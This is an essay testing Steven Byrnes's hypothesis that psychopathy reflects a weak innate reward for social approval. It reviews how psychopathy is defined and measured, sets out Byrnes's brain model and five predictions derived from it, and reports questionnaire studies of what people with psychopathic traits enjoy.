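# Psychopathy and the Enjoyment of Social Approval: A Test of the Approval-Reward Hypothesis

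## What psychopathy is and how social reward is defined

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of shallow emotion, lack of empathy, manipulation, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour. Psychologists have studied it mostly in prisons and secure hospitals, but they also measure milder degrees of the same traits in students, office workers and people recruited online. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that most people have an innate reward for being approved of, and that psychopathy shows what a person is like when that reward is weak or missing. Whether he is right depends partly on who counts as psychopathic and what it means to find approval rewarding, both of which are less settled than everyday use of the words suggests.

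### Traits, facets and neighbouring labels

Most researchers now treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. Psychopathic traits vary continuously across the population (Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues, 2014, *Inverted Social Reward*), and they appear in community samples as well as prison samples. On this view, a "psychopath" is someone whose score passes a cutoff that researchers have set. Studies of ordinary volunteers mostly compare people with somewhat higher and somewhat lower scores, few of whom would pass the cutoff.

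The traits fall into four facets, which *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* defines. The Affective facet is diminished empathy, remorse and warmth towards others. The Interpersonal facet is a grandiose, deceptive and manipulative manner. The Lifestyle facet is impulsive, parasitic and erratic living. The Antisocial facet is low tolerance of frustration and a long-standing disregard for social norms, which need not be criminal. The four correlate well enough for statisticians to model a single overarching trait, but one person's scores can differ quite a lot between facets. A charming manipulator has obvious uses for other people's approval, while a hot-tempered rule-breaker may have few, so a total score can hide a difference that the facet scores would show.

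Antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) is a psychiatric diagnosis based mainly on conduct. In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, the forensic psychologist Ava Green writes that people can do a great deal of harm without having the emotional features of psychopathy, or be emotionally detached without breaking the law. The DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy and describes the term as a synonym for ASPD. In *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026) disagree that the two are the same. Many people with ASPD do not have high psychopathic traits, and a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not meet the criteria for ASPD. They use one third as a conservative estimate of the share of people with ASPD who have high psychopathic traits.

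*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative model in the same manual. This model adds a psychopathic variant of ASPD with low anxiousness, low social withdrawal and high attention seeking. Seeking attention does not necessarily mean seeking approval, since a person can enjoy being stared at or feared.

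"Sociopath" has no agreed clinical meaning. Some people use it for psychopathy, some for ASPD, and some for antisocial behaviour that they attribute to upbringing.

### How psychologists measure it

The standard clinical instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991, drawing on earlier case descriptions by the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. A trained rater conducts a semi-structured interview, reads the person's files, and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a total of 0 to 40. The usual cut-off is 30, though 25 sometimes marks "subclinical" psychopathy (Sanz-García, Gesteira et al., 2021, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*). Researchers often group the items into two factors. Factor 1 covers charm, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of remorse, and Factor 2 covers impulsivity, irresponsibility, aggression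 and rule-breaking.

A score of 30 is equivalent to fifteen items that fully apply. Two people could therefore both reach it while sharing only ten of those items. The Affective facet has just four items, so someone could in principle score 30 with none of the callousness that most people consider central to psychopathy.

Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and several items record criminal history, including juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. *Validation of the Psychopathic Processing and Personality Assessment in the Czech Republic* raises the worry that this is circular, because psychopathy cannot explain crime if crime is one of its symptoms. It also questions whether a tool designed around male Canadian offenders suits women. Two rival models leave criminal behaviour out of the definition. Scott Lilienfeld's model includes "fearless dominance", a mixture of social influence,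 fearlessness and resistance to stress. The triarchic model uses boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Both models therefore include some traits that benefit the person who has them.

The PCL-R takes hours to administer and requires access to files, so studies of the general public mostly use questionnaires. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale Short Form (SRP-SF) has 28 statements, seven for each facet, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Foulkes and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with the PCL-R and has the same four-factor structure. In their online sample of 505 adults, answers to the items within each facet were acceptably consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was .86 for Interpersonal, .80 for Lifestyle and .76 for Affective, but only .61 for Antisocial, so weak correlations with that facet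 are less trustworthy.

Green points to a paradox in asking people to report a trait that involves lying. Studying approval adds a further difficulty, because people who care what others think have more reason to play down their callousness on a questionnaire than people who don't. High scorers may then be, in part, the people who mind least about looking bad, which alone could produce a link between psychopathy and indifference to approval. Anonymity should reduce this effect but probably not eliminate it.

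### How common it is

The 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples from 15 studies, covering 11,497 adults, none of them from prisons or clinics. It estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%, but individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, and the pooled figure varied considerably with the group studied and the instrument used.

| Group or instrument | Pooled prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
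|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The figure for organisations, which is probably the source of some headlines about psychopathic bosses, comes from three studies with a total of 668 people. The gap between the PCL-R and the other instruments was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the type of sample.

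Some of the variation comes from where researchers set the cutoff. Three of the questionnaire studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference population will score above that cutoff, whatever the questionnaire measures.

Stricter definitions of psychopathy give lower prevalence estimates. In a 2022 Spanish study, Sanz-García and colleagues translated several rival models of psychopathy into traits on a single personality inventory. For most models, they required 75% of the defining traits to lie at least one standard deviation from the mean. Among 682 adults, they estimated the prevalence of clinical psychopathy at around 0.55% and subclinical psychopathy at around 1.65%, with no significant difference between the sexes. The sample was not random, because the participants were relatives and friends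 of psychology students. Chinchilla and colleagues cite 0.7% for Great Britain. About 1% is a reasonable working estimate for clinical psychopathy, though the true figure could be higher or lower. In the North American prison samples used to set norms for the PCL-R, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women scored 30 or more.

### Whether it is one condition at all

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who teaches philosophy and forensic science at the University of Toronto, doubts that psychopathy is a real condition. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) reviews research from 1980 to 2024 on five common claims about psychopathy, including that people with the diagnosis are more dangerous than other offenders and that they have distinctive brain abnormalities. He concludes that the evidence either fails to support these claims or refutes them. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that researchers keep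 taking up after it has failed its tests, and says that scientists have never documented a clear case of someone who fits the whole description.

Larsen's best evidence concerns lack of empathy, the trait most people would name first. He wrote a systematic review with Sonya McLaren, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava, which is featured in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* Green reports its main result: across 66 studies and 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists, 89% of the tests failed to show that people with more psychopathic traits had less empathy. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), a review that Larsen co-wrote, found mostly null relationships between psychopathy and that brain region. In an interview for The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025), Larsen added that brain-scan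 studies of prisoners seldom control properly for head injury, drug use or solitary confinement, so even the positive findings are hard to interpret.

Green accepts the null results but disputes what follows from them. She argues that naming the emotion in a photographed face is a narrow task, and that a person may do it well and still feel no concern, or may have ordinary empathy and switch it off when it gets in the way. If the traits are continuous, sharp differences between groups are unlikely. Prison samples also score high on Factor 2, while people with marked Factor 1 traits may be living outside prison, so different studies may be measuring different parts of the construct. These points are reasonable, but a deficit that standard tests cannot detect, and that the person can turn on and off, is difficult to disprove.

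Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist whom The Marshall Project also interviewed, objects that Larsen has no alternative explanation for why a small number of people commit so many crimes. Chinchilla and colleagues cite a study of civil psychiatric patients in which 50% of those with psychopathy committed a violent act within a year, compared with 22% of the others. Larsen's claim is about differences among offenders, so both can be true. This kind of prediction also gives little support to the idea that psychopathy is a personality type, since a checklist that records past offending should predict future offending anyway.

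There is better evidence on the defenders' side. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* found that prisoners with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern for others, and that this held after controlling for self-reported perspective-taking. A meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), found that manipulative interpersonal traits correlated at −0.25 with affective empathy (being moved by others' feelings) and at −0.16 with cognitive empathy (understanding those feelings). Boldness was unrelated to cognitive empathy.

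These correlations are small, but the small size of the 66 studies explains only part of the gap. The studies averaged about 87 people each. At that size, true correlations between −0.16 and −0.25 should reach significance in very roughly a third to two thirds of tests, but only 11% showed the deficit. The kind of measure may account for some of the rest, since psychopathy seems to correlate more strongly with people's descriptions of their own concern for others than with their performance on laboratory tasks.

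This evidence makes a modest average reduction in concern for others believable, but it does not establish a total absence of concern. Byrnes's proposal also includes a claim about degree and a claim about total absence. The first is that approval reward is weaker in people with more psychopathic traits. This requires only that the traits vary along a continuum, and it is compatible with Larsen's criticism as long as the scores measure something. The second is that some people lack approval reward entirely, and correlations among volunteers cannot show that such people exist.

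### What it means to find approval rewarding

Foulkes and colleagues define social reward as whatever is motivating or pleasurable in our dealings with other people. The definition covers company, sex, kindness and power over others as well as praise. It also combines motivation and pleasure, though a person can have one without the other.

A salesman might work hard for his customers' praise because it pleases him. Neuroscientists call the pleasure he feels when praised "liking" and his motivation to seek more praise "wanting". The two usually occur together, but a person can keep seeking compliments long after they have stopped giving him much pleasure. A second salesman might work just as hard for the same praise because customers who like him sign contracts. He wants approval too, and may be better at getting it. Philosophers would say that approval has intrinsic value for the first salesman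 and instrumental value for the second.

All of this can be described as "enjoying approval", and people answering a questionnaire such as the Social Reward Questionnaire, whose items begin "I enjoy", must each decide which of these senses to answer for. Watching the two men at work would not distinguish them either, but removing the payoff would help. If a customer who had already signed and was about to emigrate wrote a warm letter of thanks, the first salesman would keep it, but the second would have no use for it.

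Even this test can mislead, because useful things tend to become pleasant. After twenty years of seeing smiles lead to commissions, the second man may feel slight pleasure at any smile, even one that can earn him nothing. That pleasure would be real but learned, and Byrnes's claim is about an innate reward.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, has a more exact vocabulary for this. There a reward is a number that arrives after an action and changes how likely the learner is to repeat it. The number can be negative, and nothing in the definition requires the learner to feel anything. In the simplest version, the learner keeps an estimate of how good each action is and corrects it after every try:

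new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the first salesman tries a joke. His starting estimate is 0 and α is 0.1. The customer laughs, which is a reward of +1 for the salesman, and the estimate rises to 0.1. The next customer winces, a reward of −1, and the estimate drops to −0.01, so the salesman is now very slightly less inclined to tell the joke than when he began.

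For the second salesman, the laugh and the wince are both worth 0 in themselves, and the commission is the reward. He still learns to tell the joke if it sells, because slightly richer versions of the same rule pass value back from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it. The laugh then gains value for him because it predicts money, and it loses that value if laughing customers stop buying. The first salesman still finds the laugh rewarding after sales stop.

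The signal can be positive or negative, so a person who lacked it would neither enjoy praise nor be bothered by contempt or disappointment, unless these had other bad consequences. Evidence about shame and the fear of disapproval therefore bears on Byrnes's proposal as directly as evidence about the enjoyment of compliments.

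## The hypothesis that psychopathy is a missing approval reward

Byrnes uses "reward" in this reinforcement-learning sense. He pictures the brain as a learner with a built-in reward function, which scores pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and dozens of other things as good or bad. He thinks that in most people it also scores approval as good. He developed the idea in blog posts between 2024 and 2026, because he wants to know what stops most people from being ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he argues that a superintelligent AI would lack this restraint unless its designers found a way to add it. His account of psychopathy is a by-product of that work, confined to a short passage, a footnote and some replies to readers, so testing it means starting from the larger theory.

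### How a brain could reward approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum learn from experience, starting more or less from scratch. Genes specify the circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce the rewards. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he uses "innate drive" only for a circuit of this second kind. He uses "desire" for a learned idea, such as getting a promotion, that was in mind just before a reward and now seems good in itself. The brain unlearns a desire if it stops predicting reward.

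This division makes social rewards hard to explain. Suppose Jun tells Ana that Ben likes her. Ana feels pleased at once, but understanding the sentence depends on the parts of her brain that learned English and who Ben is. Her genes could not have prepared the hypothalamus for news about Ben, so Byrnes has to explain how the news can reach it.

His account begins with crude innate detectors. The brainstem appears to have some for spiders and snakes, and he thinks it has others for human faces, voices and ways of walking. Together, the human detectors switch on a signal that amounts to "thinking about a person". Learned predictors then allow thoughts alone to trigger the signal. Someone who fears spiders becomes jumpy when she hears that there is one behind her, because her brain has learned which thoughts go with the alarm. In the same way, thinking about someone who is miles away can switch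 on the person signal.

The next step is more original and less certain. Byrnes proposes that while the person signal is on, Ana's attention briefly leaves the state of her own body. Some predictors in her brain have learned from her own pleasures and pains to recognise when she feels good or bad. They keep running while her attention is elsewhere, but now respond to the feelings she associates with Ben. For a fraction of a second, activity that would normally mean "I feel bad" means "Ben feels bad". The hypothalamus thus receives an estimate of Ben's mood, but no information about what he is seeing or thinking.

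Byrnes proposes that a "compassion / spite circuit" turns this estimate into a reward, using two further quantities. One is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. Ana finds Ben's pleasure rewarding and his distress unpleasant if he counts as a friend, and the reverse if he counts as an enemy. Byrnes suspects that this setting depends on two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as happens with hunger and fullness, so that Ana could switch quickly between the two attitudes but not hold both at once.

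The other quantity is phasic physiological arousal, a jump in bodily activation that lasts a fraction of a second when she notices Ben or thinks of him. Byrnes gives the example of a neighbour and a boss, both of whom he would count as friends. The boss's mood affects him more, because dealings with a boss have higher stakes, and arousal tracks the stakes. He draws the circuit as a diagram, but it amounts to roughly this:

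reward to Ana = F × A × P

F is positive if Ben is a friend and negative if he is an enemy, A is the jump in Ana's arousal, and P is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) Ben seems to Ana.

Nothing in the formula mentions approval. Byrnes's argument is that approval comes free, because of when the circuit is most active. Eye contact sets it off strongly, and so does someone walking up and saying hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about Ana. The feelings she learns to care about are therefore, to a large extent, feelings about her. In *Social drives 1* he sorts the circuit's output into four streams:

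| | Ben is not thinking about Ana | Ben is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben is a friend** | Sympathy reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval reward: she wants him to be pleased with her |
| **Ben is an enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight with him |

These four streams are labels for loose clusters of situations, and the theory proposes that one mechanism produces them all. This makes the account of psychopathy possible, because a single change in the mechanism would alter every stream.

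### From credit-seeking to pride

Approval reward would lead most directly to seeking credit and avoiding blame. Byrnes includes much ordinary helpfulness here, along with hiding mistakes, sugar-coating bad news and competing for recognition. When people want to be liked in general, rather than for a particular favour, this wish becomes a motive for prestige, which is status that others grant freely out of admiration. Some theorists would treat prestige as the primary motive. On their view, Ana brings Ben good news to rise in his opinion. Byrnes thinks that Ben's pleasure at the news is itself Ana's reward and that her gain in standing is incidental, but he concedes that the two accounts predict roughly the same behaviour.

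He traces norm-following to the same source. People take up whatever their "friends and idols" admire, which may be honesty, skateboarding or rigour in philosophy. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. A philosophy paper, *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, is compatible with this view. It argues that from early in human history, approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment, which started a process that passed norms on. The argument requires approval to be rewarding, but it would hold equally well if people had only learned to value approval for what it brings.

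Norm enforcement is harder to explain. A reader pointed out that punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Approval reward could therefore keep the practice going but could hardly start it. Byrnes replied that people first learn what anger means from ordinary quarrels. When two sisters want different dinners and one gets angry with the other, everyone learns that people get angry at what they dislike. Anger at a liar then signals one's own honesty. He admitted that he had not worked out in detail how the quarrel makes one sister something like an enemy to the other.

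The theory relies on the learned predictors to explain why people behave well even when nobody is watching. These predictors feed into the reward circuit, so a thought can produce an actual reward and not just the expectation of one. If Ana realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment, the realisation alone gives her the reward. Byrnes thinks that imagining a friend's admiration gives a weaker version of the same reward, and that people do this constantly and mostly without noticing, perhaps 10,000 times a day, though that figure is a guess. He identifies the result with pride. When someone important praises one of his posts, for example, he feels a strong urge to reread it, apparently to imagine that person enjoying each paragraph.

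Imagined disapproval would work the same way. A person sitting on a sealed box with a large spider inside may feel anxious even though they know the spider cannot get out. Someone who breaks a promise that nobody will ever check may feel a twinge because the situation resembles others in which people found out.

### What low arousal would change

Byrnes mostly writes "sociopath" rather than "psychopath". He proposes that such people have constitutionally low physiological arousal. Arousal multiplies the output of the compassion / spite circuit, so all of the circuit's output would be faint. He says that hunger and most other drives do not pass through this multiplier, so they would keep their normal strength.

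To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose Ana's arousal falls to a fifth of its usual size and nothing else about her changes.

| Event | F | Usual A | P | Usual reward | Reward with A at one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her boss is pleased with her | +1 | 1.0 | +10 | +10 | +2 |
| A friend is miserable about something else | +1 | 0.8 | −10 | −8 | −1.6 |
| A rival is miserable about something else | −1 | 0.5 | −10 | +5 | +1 |
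| She eats dinner when hungry | n/a | n/a | n/a | +6 | +6 |

If Ana has to choose between eating now and cheering up her friend, she usually helps, because dinner is worth 6 to her and ending her friend's misery is worth 8. When her arousal is low, ending the misery is worth only 1.6, so she eats. Other people's feelings now matter less to her than dinner, but she has not become cruel, and she enjoys her rival's misery less than before.

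This result depends on leaving hunger out of the multiplication. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggested what he called a more elegant possibility, that arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse. Dinner would then fall to 1.2 while helping the friend stayed at 1.6, so Ana would make the same choice as before and might be listless but not callous. The account of psychopathy therefore needs the less elegant version, for which Byrnes gives no independent evidence.

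The formula also makes a complete absence of approval reward unlikely, because it multiplies by the arousal response, which would have to be exactly zero. He writes that sociopaths have very little approval reward or none, and elsewhere he guesses that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow norms, with sociopaths and similar people making up the rest. A fainter reward in people with lower arousal follows more naturally from the formula and fits better with psychopathic traits that vary by degree.

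Psychopaths have a reputation for wanting power, which seems to conflict with the hypothesis. Byrnes responds by separating prestige from dominance, which is status taken through fear or force. He had already suggested in *Social status part 2/2* that people have one innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, and that the strength of each varies greatly between people. The "drive to feel feared" would reward a person when someone submits to them, as a rat does by rolling on its back. This drive makes evolutionary sense because an animal whose rivals submit gets first pick of food and mates without a fight. When asked why sociopaths often seek status, Byrnes answered that prestige-seeking comes mainly from approval reward and is very weak in a central type of sociopath, while the drive to feel feared may be strong in some of them and weak in others.

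This answer also has a problem. In 2024, Byrnes sketched the drive to feel feared in parallel with the compassion / spite circuit and combined it with arousal too, so low arousal should weaken the pleasure of being feared as well as the pleasure of being liked. To keep dominance intact, he would have to exempt it from the arousal multiplier, as he does with hunger, or suppose that some sociopaths start with an unusually strong drive to feel feared. Either could be true, but low arousal doesn't imply them.

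Not everyone with an ASPD diagnosis would have this condition. Byrnes first explained ASPD in general by low arousal, then narrowed the explanation to a subset. He now thinks the diagnosis covers basically two groups, one with something like an anger disorder and one with low arousal, and that "sociopath" in popular use usually refers to the second. In his view, narcissistic personality disorder comes from an unusually strong arousal response to other people's attention, which would make it close to the opposite of psychopathy. That fits poorly with the grandiosity in the Interpersonal facet of psychopathy, though he stresses that people with the disorder need not think highly of themselves and may just feel terrible when they don't.

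Byrnes is more confident in some parts of the theory than others. He describes the general picture of a learning brain with innate drives as "rock-solid", and he is just as sure of the person detectors and learned predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the brief simulation of other people's feelings. He calls the compassion / spite circuit and the drive to feel feared "much more new and speculative", and says they are probably oversimplified. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy. He calls the explanation of psychopathy "a simple theory that I like", and the division of ASPD into two groups a low-confidence "hot-take".

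### Five predictions

Byrnes does not set out tests of the account, but the theory is definite enough to yield five predictions.

If the hypothesis is right, people with marked psychopathic traits should get less pleasure than other people from praise that can't earn them anything. The effect should be clearest in those who score high on the Affective facet, since Byrnes might assign hot-tempered rule-breakers to the anger group. The prediction fails if callous people enjoy such praise as much as anyone else does. Evidence that they enjoy admiration in general would count less against it, because admiration is usually useful.

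If psychopathy is a missing approval reward, people with psychopathic traits should still want power over others about as much as most people do. Researchers can test this separately from the desire for approval. Cheng et al. (2013) found that dominance and prestige were distinct routes up a social hierarchy, and that people who took the dominant route were not well liked. In their second study, which used an eye tracker, participants watching short clips of group interactions looked more at dominant people and at prestigious people than at those who were neither. Someone who does not care about being liked can therefore still get attention. If people with psychopathic traits cared as little about being feared as about being admired, it would be more accurate to describe them as generally indifferent to others than as missing an approval reward.

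The hypothesis would also have trouble explaining an unusually strong enjoyment of dominance. Low approval reward could make a person bully more often, since the victim's hatred and the bystanders' disgust would not put him off, but it gives no reason why he should enjoy bullying more than others would. Low arousal should reduce schadenfreude. Byrnes has suggested that some psychopaths are cruel because low arousal leaves them bored and cruelty is stimulating. That might explain the enjoyment, but it is a further hypothesis that would need its own evidence.

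**The theory predicts weak shame, weak pride and little norm-following when unobserved**, because all three depend on imagined approval or disapproval. Strong shame in callous people would count against the theory, unless it was actually annoyance at the consequences of being caught. Cheng et al. (2010) linked "authentic" pride to prestige and "hubristic" pride to dominance. A boastful psychopath is consistent with the theory, because it predicts a shortage of only authentic pride.

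The best test of norm-following would use rules that protect nobody. Someone who could secretly hurt another person but doesn't may be acting on sympathy, whereas someone who follows a dress code while home alone is more likely to be motivated by what they imagine others would think. If the hypothesis is right, an audience with no power to help or harm should also have little effect on people with psychopathic traits. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if such an audience improved their behaviour as much as it improved everyone else's.

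**Low arousal.** The arousal that matters here is the brief jump that comes with noticing or thinking about a person. A low resting heart rate would therefore support the theory only indirectly, and a normal one would not refute it. Byrnes notes that pupil size follows changes on a scale of about a second and that skin conductance is slower still, so even good instruments may miss the fastest part of the response. If callous people showed jumps of normal size when someone looked them in the eye or criticised them, that would rule out the proposed cause. The general claim that psychopaths have low arousal was disputed long before Byrnes took it up. A review, *Psychopathy and arousal* (1977), concluded that their arousal was more variable than other people's.

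The theory holds that one multiplier scales the rewards of both sympathy and approval, so a person whose low arousal has blunted their sympathy should also care less about approval. This prediction would fail if many people had low arousal and blunted sympathy but a normal desire to be liked.

Byrnes complicates this last prediction in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, where he observes that some people seem to care much more about being admired than about others' welfare. He attributes this to what triggers their circuits. He imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to a person at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit is mostly active when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration more than she learns compassion. In a footnote he guesses that people with low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, have a higher ratio of status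 drive to compassion drive, though he had not checked this and did not consider it a strong prediction.

Halving both rewards would not change their ratio, but a threshold would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eye contact produces 10 units of arousal and a glimpse of someone across the room produces 4, and that the circuit's response equals the amount of arousal above 3. The responses are then 7 and 1. If arousal halves, to 5 and 2, the responses become 2 and 0. Sympathy for the person across the room disappears, while the response to eye contact falls to less than a third of its original strength. The theory is therefore compatible with a callous person who retains some taste for admiration, but not with one who has low arousal, no sympathy and an undiminished taste for admiration.

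### Whether any result could count against it

Suppose a survey finds that people with psychopathic traits love compliments. A defender of the theory can reply that they want admiration only as a means to something else. If the survey had found that they were indifferent to compliments, the defender would have claimed it as support. The theory therefore predicts neither result, because its defenders can fit it to both.

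The reply has some plausibility. Byrnes allows that a sociopath might seek prestige as a means to something else, and one reader described how this could happen. In this account, an intelligent sociopath finds that other people control access to many useful things, and learns how to influence them. Sometimes the easiest way is to be admired. A salesman who likes being liked because it helps him sell is a milder case. But the explanation needs separate evidence each time someone uses it, and Byrnes's theory of learning indicates what that evidence would be.

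Byrnes holds that people want to do something either because it has regularly come just before an innate reward or because it serves a further goal they have consciously in mind. A person who seeks admiration purely as a means should therefore know what it is for. He should also lose interest once it stops being useful, because on this account the brain unlearns desires that no longer predict reward. Someone with marked psychopathic traits who kept seeking compliments from strangers he would never meet again, with nothing to gain, would be a counterexample to the hypothesis. One laboratory session might not be enough to show this, since a learned pleasure can outlast its usefulness for a while. A study that withdrew the benefit over several weeks would be more convincing.

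Diagnosis can also protect the hypothesis from counterexamples, in a way that is harder to notice. A reader told Byrnes that she had almost no guilt or concern for others, and that people close to her and a psychiatrist had compared her to a sociopath, but that she had a strong drive to be liked. He replied, stressing that he was speculating, that he ruled out the low-arousal type partly because she was sensitive to others' opinions. He suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it. She doubted that this was the full explanation, because her childhood emotions had been intense and she could still notice strong ones.

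His guess about her may well be right, but using it as a rule for choosing research subjects would be circular. If researchers remove everyone who cares about approval from the low-arousal group, the people left in it will not care about approval, whether or not the hypothesis is true. To avoid this, they would have to select the group by callousness or measured arousal before asking about approval. Moving people who don't fit the hypothesis into the anger group after seeing the results would also make the test circular.

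Other readers complained that the concept has no sharp boundary. Byrnes says that a person who saves up for a car is usually drawing on approval reward, in the form of pride in the plan. One reader replied that a concept this broad can stretch to cover almost anything, and that it was unclear how its predictions differ from those of a rival theory. Byrnes gives the complaint some support when he describes his reward streams as loose clusters. He has also wondered whether it is a well-defined question if approval reward produces exactly a desire for status, since people may adjust what they mean by "status" to fit whatever it produces. When pride, habit and foresight would all lead a person to save the money, watching them save it cannot show which one caused the saving.

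A reader proposed a rival explanation that needs no innate reward for approval. On this view, people could simply learn to ask what their community would approve of, because it is a sensible shortcut in a world too complicated to calculate. Byrnes generally replies to such proposals that nearly everyone should pick up a reliably useful habit, yet people in the same culture differ widely in how much status motivates them. This reply is not decisive, because approval may have been more useful to some people than to others.

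Psychopathy offers a better comparison. An intelligent person with psychopathic traits depends on other people about as much as anyone does, so the shortcut should be just as useful to him and he should learn it. If he doesn't, Byrnes can say that he never found approval rewarding or disapproval painful. But he might also learn poorly from punishment of any kind. An experiment could separate these explanations by testing how well the same people learn from losing money and from disapproval. If they learned normally from losing money but poorly from disapproval, the result would favour Byrnes, while poor learning from both would suggest a broader problem.

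## Questionnaires on what people with psychopathic traits enjoy

Byrnes's theory predicts that callous people get less pleasure from praise than other people do, and the simplest way to check is to ask them. Lucy Foulkes, a psychologist then at University College London, and her colleagues asked three groups totalling more than 1,100 adults and teenagers. Adults with more psychopathic traits said they enjoyed admiration about as much as everyone else did, but enjoyed kindness less and cruelty more. Callous teenagers said they enjoyed admiration slightly less than other teenagers did.

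Most of these findings are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. That share is 25% for a correlation of .50 and 1% for a correlation of .10.

### The Social Reward Questionnaire

Foulkes, Viding and colleagues (2014), in *Social Reward Questionnaire (SRQ)*, set out to measure how much people enjoy different kinds of social contact. Earlier experiments tended to use one kind of stimulus, such as a smiling face, to represent all of these. From existing theories and questionnaires, the team listed 19 possible social rewards, including being admired, popularity, leadership, dominance, cruelty and submissiveness. They wrote 123 statements beginning "I enjoy", and a panel of eight researchers scored how well each statement represented its reward. The team then gave the best 75 statements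 to 305 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that the same people tend to agree with, and found nine groups. They discarded three that were weak or very narrow and kept the best statements from the other six. The final questionnaire has 23 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Another 505 people then completed it, and their answers fitted the same six groups well.

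| Subscale | What it covers | Sample item | Average rating (505 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | Flattery, being liked, positive attention | "I enjoy achieving recognition from others" | 5.1 |
| Negative Social Potency | Being cruel and callous, using others | "I enjoy embarrassing others" | 2.0 |
| Passivity | Letting others take control and decide | "I enjoy following someone else's rules" | 3.1 |
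| Prosocial Interactions | Kind, reciprocal relationships | "I enjoy treating others fairly" | 6.0 |
| Sexual Relationships | Frequent sexual experiences | "I enjoy having an active sex life" | 5.1 |
| Sociability | Group interactions | "I enjoy going to parties" | 4.6 |

The original list included leadership, dominance and competition, but none of the six subscales covers them. The Admiration subscale has only four items. It was also the least stable when 45 people retook the questionnaire about 12 days later, with a correlation of .69 between the two occasions, compared with .88 for Negative Social Potency.

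The instructions cover everyone in a person's life, from partners and family to people they have just met. People who have never experienced something, such as being admired, have to guess how much they would enjoy it.

### Admiration, kindness and cruelty in adults

The 505 people also filled in the SRP-SF, a 28-item psychopathy questionnaire. Foulkes and colleagues compared the two sets of answers, then repeated the comparison in person with 110 men aged 18 to 39 from University College London's volunteer pools, nine in ten of whom were students. These men also took reaction-time tests involving money and Facebook "Likes". The researchers expected people with more psychopathic traits to enjoy cruelty more and kindness less. They also expected such people to enjoy admiration more, because they tend to be narcissistic. The researchers were therefore not looking for the deficit that Byrnes's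 theory predicts.

In the table, a dagger (†) marks correlations that were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Enjoyment of | Sample | Affective | Interpersonal | Lifestyle | Antisocial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | Online | .01 | .10† | .07 | −.06 | .05 |
| Admiration | London men | .06 | .21† | .10 | −.09 | .12 |
| Negative Social Potency | Online | .63† | .65† | .50† | .60† | .70† |
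| Negative Social Potency | London men | .56† | .60† | .36† | .32† | .58† |
| Prosocial Interactions | Online | −.43† | −.39† | −.27† | −.45† | −.45† |
| Prosocial Interactions | London men | −.26† | −.02 | −.12 | −.22 | −.19 |

Total psychopathy shared 49% of its variation with the enjoyment of cruelty among the online participants and 34% among the London men. It shared 20% with the enjoyment of kindness in the online group and 4% in the London group, where the correlation was not significant. It shared 0.25% with the enjoyment of admiration in the online group and 1.4% in the London group, and both tiny correlations were positive.

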